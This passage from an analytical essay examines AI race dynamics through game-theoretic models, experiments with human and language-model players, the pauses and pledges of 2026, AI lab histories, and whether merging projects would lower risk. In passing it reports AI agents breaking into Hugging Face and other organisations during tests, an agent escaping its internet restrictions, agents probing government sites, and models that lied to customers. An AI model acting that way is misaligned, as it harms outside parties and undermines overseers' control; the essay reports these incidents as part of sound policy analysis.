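| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

One project's restraint thus reduces total risk by less than a third as much as the same restraint would as a rule for every project. Most of that reduction comes from the project's own slowdown. If one project almost stopped and its rivals stayed at 50%, total risk would fall from 75% to 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by only another 4 points.

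Even this depends on Gan's assumption that each project carries a third of the hazard. If a project almost stops, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. If only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe, the slowed project's safety would hardly affect the total risk, which would be about 70% with the rivals at the same pace.

Under Gan's payoff formula, a project that almost stops loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the rivals are more likely to survive and have one fewer competitor for the prize. A project that slows to 10% loses almost nothing and still raises its rivals' payoffs by about 40%. A company might therefore accept moderate restraint on its own, but it would prefer that another company slow down instead.

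### Credible commitments and a cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic about imitation. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, their model implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off.

The invented example used earlier to illustrate their model gives the same result. Two projects each spend 28% of their resources on speed, and the total risk is also 28%. If one commits to 25%, the other goes down to 27%, and the total risk falls to 26%. The rival slows because a more careful opponent makes the race worth more to it, so it has less reason to end the race quickly. Both projects gain, but the rival's expected payoff rises by about 10% and the committed project's by only 1%. A commitment to 10% would bring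 the rival down to 24% and the total risk to 20%, but it would reduce the committed project's payoff by more than a third, so self-interest alone supports only a small commitment.

The commitment also has to be believable. A company can withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, and rivals who expect this have no reason to slow down.

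A government might find it easier to commit, because its project doesn't need to win to pay investors. The Harris School reports that a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. It adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments".

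A public project makes private ones more careful only if losing to it is better for them than the race they are already in. In the invented example, that race is worth about +0.33 to each of two private projects. Losing to a public project that puts 10% of its resources into speed is worth −0.10, because the loser gets no prize and faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. So if a public project as large as each of them enters, the private projects slightly increase the share of resources they put into speed, from 28% to 29%. The total risk still falls, from 28% to 26%, because the public project may win.

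With ten private projects, the race is worth about −0.18 to each, so each would be better off losing to the careful public project. But even if the public project has as many resources as all ten together, the private projects reduce their spending on speed by less than half a percentage point. The total risk falls from 36% to 30%, almost entirely because the public project sometimes wins instead of a private one. Sharing the benefits would make the public project more effective. With two private projects, both would slow down if a public victory gave each a benefit worth more than about a quarter of the prize.

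### Racing or pacing

In these models each project chooses its pace once, so it can't threaten to speed up later if a rival breaks its word. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and observe each other's progress. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The firms are "pacing" when they advance together exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

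To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow about 5 percentage points faster each year. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up about 10 points of growth. The outcome depends on how these figures compare with the danger above the threshold, assumed here to be constant:

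- Below 5% a year, lasting restraint is impossible, because each firm would do better by racing even if the other raced in response.
- Between 5% and 10%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

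In general, if a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, the two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

In the middle range, the same restraint can succeed or fail depending on what the firms expect of each other. An observer may not be able to tell at first which is happening, because the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up, even in the equilibrium where the two then slow down together. A rival that races on for months after the leader's pause may be exploiting the pause or may be about to join it. The leader may lose little by trying to find out. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until a rival determined to race catches up, and then resumes racing, loses only about 1.5% of its expected payoff.

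Restraint also has to come early enough. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would give up too much growth and leave the leader exposed to disaster while it waited.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the invented example, the limits would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because pacing would sacrifice less growth. In Gan's model, projects instead race faster when safety research becomes more productive. The results differ partly because Gan's projects can't reward or punish one another for their pace.

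Fudenberg and Koh cover only two firms, but the reasoning extends to more. If a third firm took as much profit from each rival as the second does, three firms that all raced would grow no faster than three that paced. The lower limit would fall from 5% to zero, and the upper limit would stay at 10%. Mutual restraint could then last at lower levels of danger, because the threat of a three-way race is worse for everyone. This depends on each firm noticing quickly when either of the others speeds up. It is also nearly the reverse of Gan's result that restraint is more likely to backfire when there are more firms.

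### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models more advanced than anything they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which a firm can see its own progress but not its rival's. A firm that stops pacing can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

The length of the lag matters when the danger is in the middle range. Below that range, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above it, pacing can survive any lag. With the invented numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about one year if the danger is 5.5% a year, and up to about two years if it is 6%. AI profits can change much faster than that. If every rate were ten times as high, the two-year limit would shrink to about two and a half months.

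Embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, but only if rivals learn from them that a company has sped up. Rivals would not learn this from a report that an unreleased model is safe enough to keep training. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that hidden systems cause no danger before deployment, which the incidents of 2026 contradict.

### People playing the race

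Experiments can test whether players respond to a rival's restraint. The most relevant ones build on Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, who modelled a race in which unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development but carries a risk p of a setback that wipes out the developer's own gains. The strategies that do best spread through imitation. If AGI is near and the final prize dwarfs the earlier profits, everyone is better off with safe development when

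p > 1 − 1/s,

but safe development spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, players end up developing unsafely even though they would all do better if everyone were safe. Adding players who start safely and then copy their rival's last move doesn't change this result. When the final prize is distant and the profits along the way matter more, both these players and those who are always safe do better than unsafe ones. Copying a rival's restraint therefore does little to prevent unsafe development in a short race for a very large prize.

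In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game in pairs. In each round, playing Safe moved a player forward 1 step and playing Unsafe 1.5. Safe earned 1 point if the opponent also played Safe and 0.6 otherwise, while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 in the same two cases. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two players shared them if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers always kept their points.

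The rules make restraint very easy to exploit. In a game of average length, nine rounds, two players who always play Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player's expected score is 99. The player who stayed Safe gets 8.6. In the 10% group, two players who always play Unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always play Safe, so it isn't clear that Unsafe play is a problem there.

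Under Han and colleagues' conditions, play should differ between the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered this comparison and found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

The opponent's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 80% higher after the opponent had just played Unsafe. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that is a rise in probability from 50% to about 65%. Players were likewise more likely to play Safe after the opponent had just played Safe.

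The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant and depended on including the player's first move in the analysis. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of playing Unsafe again.

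These analyses were exploratory, and the experimenters did not assign the opponents' moves at random. Two players in the same game may therefore both move towards Unsafe play for reasons other than imitation. A setback in the game also harms only the player who has it, whereas an AGI catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment shows that people in a short contest pay attention to what a rival has just done, but it can't show how a board of directors would respond if slowing down might destroy the company or going ahead might kill everyone.

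### Language models and larger groups

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next move for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted the moves of GPT-5-nano, which depended much more on that model's position in the race.

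It isn't clear that such models understand the game. A separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model to play as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The games with three to five players involved two OpenAI models.

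| Players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Pham and colleagues don't attribute these differences to group size, because adding a player also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions. For example, if everyone plays Safe, each player earns a third of a point per round with three players, earns nothing with four, and loses a fifth of a point with five. The pilot also had no matching two-player games. An experiment that added human players while keeping the payoffs comparable would be much more informative about the effect of group size.

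### The pauses and pledges of 2026

AI companies held back some of their work in 2026, but mostly after their own incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

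Anthropic and OpenAI had both just learned that their systems had attacked outsiders, so each had a reason to pause regardless of the other's decision, though the dates could suggest that Anthropic followed OpenAI. OpenAI's broader pause in late September also followed trouble with its own systems. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that had escaped its internet restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites.

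If a company slowed down after a rival paused, without having had an incident of its own, that would be better evidence that it was responding to restraint. Even then, it might be responding to what it learned about the danger from the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may start pacing solely because it comes to believe disaster is more likely. The clearest sign of reciprocity would be a company that made its own pace conditional on its rival's.

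Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something like this on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, so the executives weren't responding to Amodei alone. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the existing firms and their profits.

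Anthropic committed to only the first of the three steps, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest example of imitation in these months because OpenAI matched a specific promise. But the promise was about access for evaluators, which delays a company far less than slowing its research would. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did.

Three days after the essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. A company can thus delay a product for its own reasons while rejecting a common rule, and such a delay is little evidence of how it would respond to a rival's restraint.

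The White House accord that followed on 29 September has no provision for companies to match each other's slowdowns either. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to write its safety controls and audits into law, but Gan points out that this would still leave each company free to choose its pace. In Gan's model, a voluntary speed limit wouldn't be enough. At the pace best for the industry as a whole, another month of delay reduces the hazard by far less than a racing project needs for the delay to be worthwhile, so each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

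The accord commits the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a common rule. Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and argues that competition authorities should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Even if agreements on pace were legal, they would still need monitoring, because a company could improve its odds of winning by secretly speeding up while the others kept to the agreed pace.

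## What happened when safety-minded laboratories were founded

The founders of OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021), xAI (2023) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) all considered AI dangerous and thought they could develop it more safely than the existing projects. Their companies' histories are evidence about whether a careful newcomer can reach the frontier, whether it stays careful, and how its rivals react. They can't show whether founding these companies raised or lowered total risk, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without them, and no AI system has caused an existential catastrophe. The four are also a biased sample, since they all attracted enough money to become well known.

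### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Another early email, among the court exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment".

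Altman's reasoning relies on AGI coming regardless and on the newcomer having a chance to build it first. It doesn't explain why the newcomer would be less likely to lose control of its system. The founders' main worry seems to have been who would control AGI. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI colleagues later told him they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In the same message, they objected to a company structure that could have let Musk become a dictator himself.

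Musk gave a more personal explanation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Musk was speaking more than ten years after the event and was suing the company, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders thought at the time.

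OpenAI had to compete for money from the start. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email to announce $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. By OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million, and other donors together gave over $90 million. In another email, Musk wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Although the non-profit had set out to keep AGI away from one large company, it came to depend on Microsoft after creating a profit-making arm in 2019 and taking $1 billion from the company.

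### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was only a modest advance on those OpenAI already sold to software developers, so rivals mainly learned how many people wanted a chatbot. Google had a comparable system, LaMDA, which it had kept from general release, partly because it thought mistakes would damage its reputation more than a small company's. Its managers now declared a "code red", and on 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day, Microsoft presented its own chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

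The release of ChatGPT is the clearest example of one of the four laboratories making a rival hurry. Google became less cautious once ChatGPT threatened its search business. It is much less certain how much earlier AGI will arrive as a result. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, and several other companies were working on chatbots, so a similar product might have started the same rush a year or two later.

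OpenAI may also have become less careful. It tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since then. Competition is a plausible reason, but OpenAI had also automated part of its testing, so shorter reviews don't necessarily mean proportionately fewer tests.

### Anthropic

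Dario Amodei and several other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said in interviews that the group expected more computing power to keep improving models, but didn't think it alone would give the models good values.

At first Anthropic held back to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. According to its *Core views on AI safety*, it trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint had not prevented the rush. Less than a year after Claude's public release, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on an index of AI capabilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

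Anthropic held back again in 2026. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In those months OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and each took first place on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI evidently didn't wait, but it had presumably begun work on both models before it could have known about the delay, so the releases don't show that it took advantage of Anthropic's caution.

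Amodei and one of his critics, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, have each listed actions that they think show what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei's list includes the Mythos delay, very strict filtering of biological information, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for export controls and for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Calvin's includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

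Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The two lists are compatible because Amodei's is mostly about precautions and Calvin's is mostly about speed, and a newcomer can take more precautions than its rivals while making them all go faster. The remark about second place also shows how a company can come to treat its concern for safety as a reason to lead.

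### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He thought the safest alternative was an extremely curious, truth-seeking AI, because it would find the universe more interesting with people in it. His reasoning resembled Altman's eight years earlier, except that OpenAI was now one of the leading competitors.

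xAI brought a lot of new resources into the race. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Even so, Grok 4 scored only about as high on the index as a model OpenAI had released in April. By April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta was still slightly below the score that GPT-5 had reached the previous August.

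Little evidence suggests that xAI was more careful than its rivals or made them more careful. It released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published a report the following month. The criticism may have contributed to this, in which case the existing companies improved the newcomer's conduct.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said their business model would protect them from short-term commercial pressure. The company planned to release nothing before it had a safe superintelligence. Rivals therefore have no product to match and may feel less pressure than a chatbot would create, but outsiders also have almost no way to judge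 how careful the company is.

Sutskever said in November 2025 that he might change the plan, partly because people would understand powerful AI better if they could see it. By then Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company and had hired Gross. A careful newcomer can therefore train or recruit people who later help a rival move faster.

All three later companies had founders who came from OpenAI. If those founders would otherwise have stayed out of AGI development, OpenAI's founding added as many as four projects to the field. If they would have worked at Google instead, its founding mainly divided the same people among more companies.

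### Policies and research that others used

The best evidence that a newcomer can improve its rivals' conduct comes from safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain kinds of serious harm. Anthropic (2026) claims that this encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

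Anthropic also says that some other companies introduced classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers.

The policies later helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Once a safety practice becomes law, rivals have to follow it even if the company that introduced it falls behind or changes its mind. A newcomer can therefore lower the risk from other projects without winning the race to AGI.

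But Anthropic didn't do this alone. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped to develop the idea. The British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. With government help, an organisation that builds no AGI might have persuaded companies to adopt such policies. A leading developer's example probably made them easier to persuade by showing that a company could make such promises and still compete.

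It is also hard to tell how much safety research depends on new companies. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers published a method for separating the internal activity of a small language model into features that people can interpret, a few weeks after independent researchers had posted much the same idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied similar methods to larger models in 2024. Anthropic's greater resources may have sped up the work, but the basic method would have existed without the company.

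Support for regulation has been uneven. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year. In 2026 Calvin criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and that it was not clearly better than passing no new law.

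Amodei later proposed letting regulators block the training or internal use of a model if its risks were unacceptable. He also wanted measures to control the pace of AI development, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Such a rule could do more than a careful company's example, but only if governments adopt it, and a company gives up much less by supporting the rule than by following it alone.

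### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies have also adopted similar reasons for relaxing their safeguards. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. The second version, in October 2024, replaced this with the much broader clause described earlier, which a rival's inadequate safeguards could trigger. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

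OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. It said that before relaxing its requirements, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

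These clauses let one careless project affect all the others. Suppose each rival has an independent 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. A company with such a clause then has a 10% chance per year of being free to relax its own safeguards if it has two rivals, and a 37% chance if it has nine. The 5% figure is invented, but the probability rises with the number of projects even if a newcomer is no more careless than the rest.

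OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, so it can't match its least careful competitor exactly, though it could come close. The existence of these clauses isn't evidence that either company has used them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

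Anthropic nevertheless rewrote its policy that month. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, which implied that it would pause if necessary. The new version dropped this pledge and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The main reason was a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

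Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. By February its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could achieve. For example, according to a report Anthropic cites, protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

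Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires reports on the company's overall risk every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Critics thought the change showed that Anthropic's promises were unreliable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic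 to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still objected that Anthropic would largely be judging its own work.

Both readings weaken the case for a careful newcomer. Either Anthropic would once have paused and competition has made it less careful, or it never would have and its earlier pledge made it look more careful than it was. But the revision didn't lower the safeguards already in place, and Anthropic has continued to meet some of its goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October Anthropic completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, ahead of a January deadline, though this claim rests on the company's own comparison. Anthropic also delayed a training run in the autumn without having pledged to do so, although TechTrenches points out that outsiders can't check the original date.

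Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only in two situations. One is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection. Each additional competitor makes this condition harder to meet. If each independently had an 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them would is 64% with two competitors and 13% with nine.

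In the other situation, Anthropic is clearly ahead. It must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and its promise to delay lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.

### How long a lead lasts

Clear leads have become rare. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

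The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but it counts changes between models, even when both belong to the same company. For example, o1 took over from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. A company's lead can last much longer than a model's. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

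Many of these leads were also too small to matter. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with an uncertainty range of more than ten points. Differences this small make the ranking less meaningful but strengthen the evidence that the projects are close together.

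The six longest leads all belong to OpenAI or Anthropic, so laboratories with safety-minded founders can reach the frontier, as the argument for founding a careful new laboratory requires. But the two have also become each other's closest rivals, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals have the strongest incentive to give up safety.

The index covers only models that Epoch AI could score, so a company may have a longer lead in private, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic had a two-month lead but needed six months to make its system safe, it could keep its promise to delay while ahead and still proceed four months too early.

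## Whether merging projects would lower the risk

If an additional AGI project can raise total risk, closing one or merging two might lower it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merged. They would no longer have to hurry for fear of each other, and the merged company could use the better of their safety methods, whereas today each can keep its methods secret. It would also make one decision about releasing a system instead of two, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

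The size of these benefits depends partly on who runs the merged company. Suppose one company's system has a 10% risk and the other's has a 30% risk, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. Total risk is then 20%. After a merger, the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on whose practices survive.

It also matters how many projects are left. The table collects results from three of the earlier models.

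| Model | Five projects | Three | Two | One |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed pool of resources (invented example) | 34% | 32% | 28% | 18% |
| Gan's baseline | 81% | 75% | 53% | 6% |
| Polborn's shared threshold, v = 0.2 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 0% |

Going from five projects to three helps only a little in the first two models, and in Polborn's it makes the remaining projects more reckless. In all three, most of the benefit comes from the last merger, which leaves one project with nobody to race against. That merger would also give one organisation sole control of AGI, and none of the three models counts this as a danger.

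### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, do treat it as a danger in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, the essay whose comments contain the urn argument. They consider a plan in which the US government merges all the American projects or closes all but the leading one. By "western" they mostly mean American, because they expect no serious AGI developer outside the United States and China. They call a project "centralised" if it is the only one doing pre-training, the first stage of building a large model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.

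A merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project may still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

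One commenter had seen no such race to the top on safety, and later pointed out that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. A defender of the essay agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better.

Another commenter thought the essay missed the main benefit of a merger, which is that it would greatly slow AI progress. When asked about the Manhattan Project, the commenter said that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it started a new effort rather than merging existing ones. But Britain did have a bomb programme, which it combined with the American one in 1943. The commenter instead cited fusion energy, saying that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one large reactor design won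 most of the funding, after which progress became very slow. Others blamed the slow progress on materials and electronics that didn't exist yet, so fusion is weak evidence about what a merger would do to AI.

A single project would probably be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. It could also investigate a warning sign without worrying that another American company would overtake it. But one reader expected the Trump administration to put somebody in charge of it who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. With several projects, a bad appointment at one would not affect the others.

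### The response from China

Merging American companies doesn't reduce the number of competing countries. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the size of the American lead matters most for the race with China. A country that is far ahead can slow down near the end without being overtaken, so pooling American computing power might make the race safer by speeding it up at first.

But the Chinese government might see the merger as proof that AGI matters more than anything else, and merge its own projects. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a long lead.

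In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, whether a merger lowers the risk can depend on how a rival responds. As an invented example, suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, while a Chinese project has a capability of 0.7 and an enmity of 1. The leader's main threat is the other American company, and the risk is 80%. The American companies then merge and pool their resources, which raises their capability to 1.2. The risk falls to 50% if the Chinese project stays at 0.7, but rises to 90% if it responds by reaching 1.1. With these numbers, the merger reduces the risk only if the Chinese project remains more than 0.2 behind.

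Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that racing with China would intensify if American projects merged, so the merger wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of AI taking over. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete or the merger is unusually efficient.

### Stolen models

Theft can add a project to the race. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Merging projects into one would leave fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each.

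A commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. An attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the attacker has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of stealing from at least one is 70%. The chance against each would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as secure as one.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that one project would probably be harder to steal from, but they expect it to attract earlier and more determined attacks. It might also be bigger than all the projects it replaced put together. In one example, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. They think the US government could give two to five projects very strong protection, although they admit they aren't security experts.

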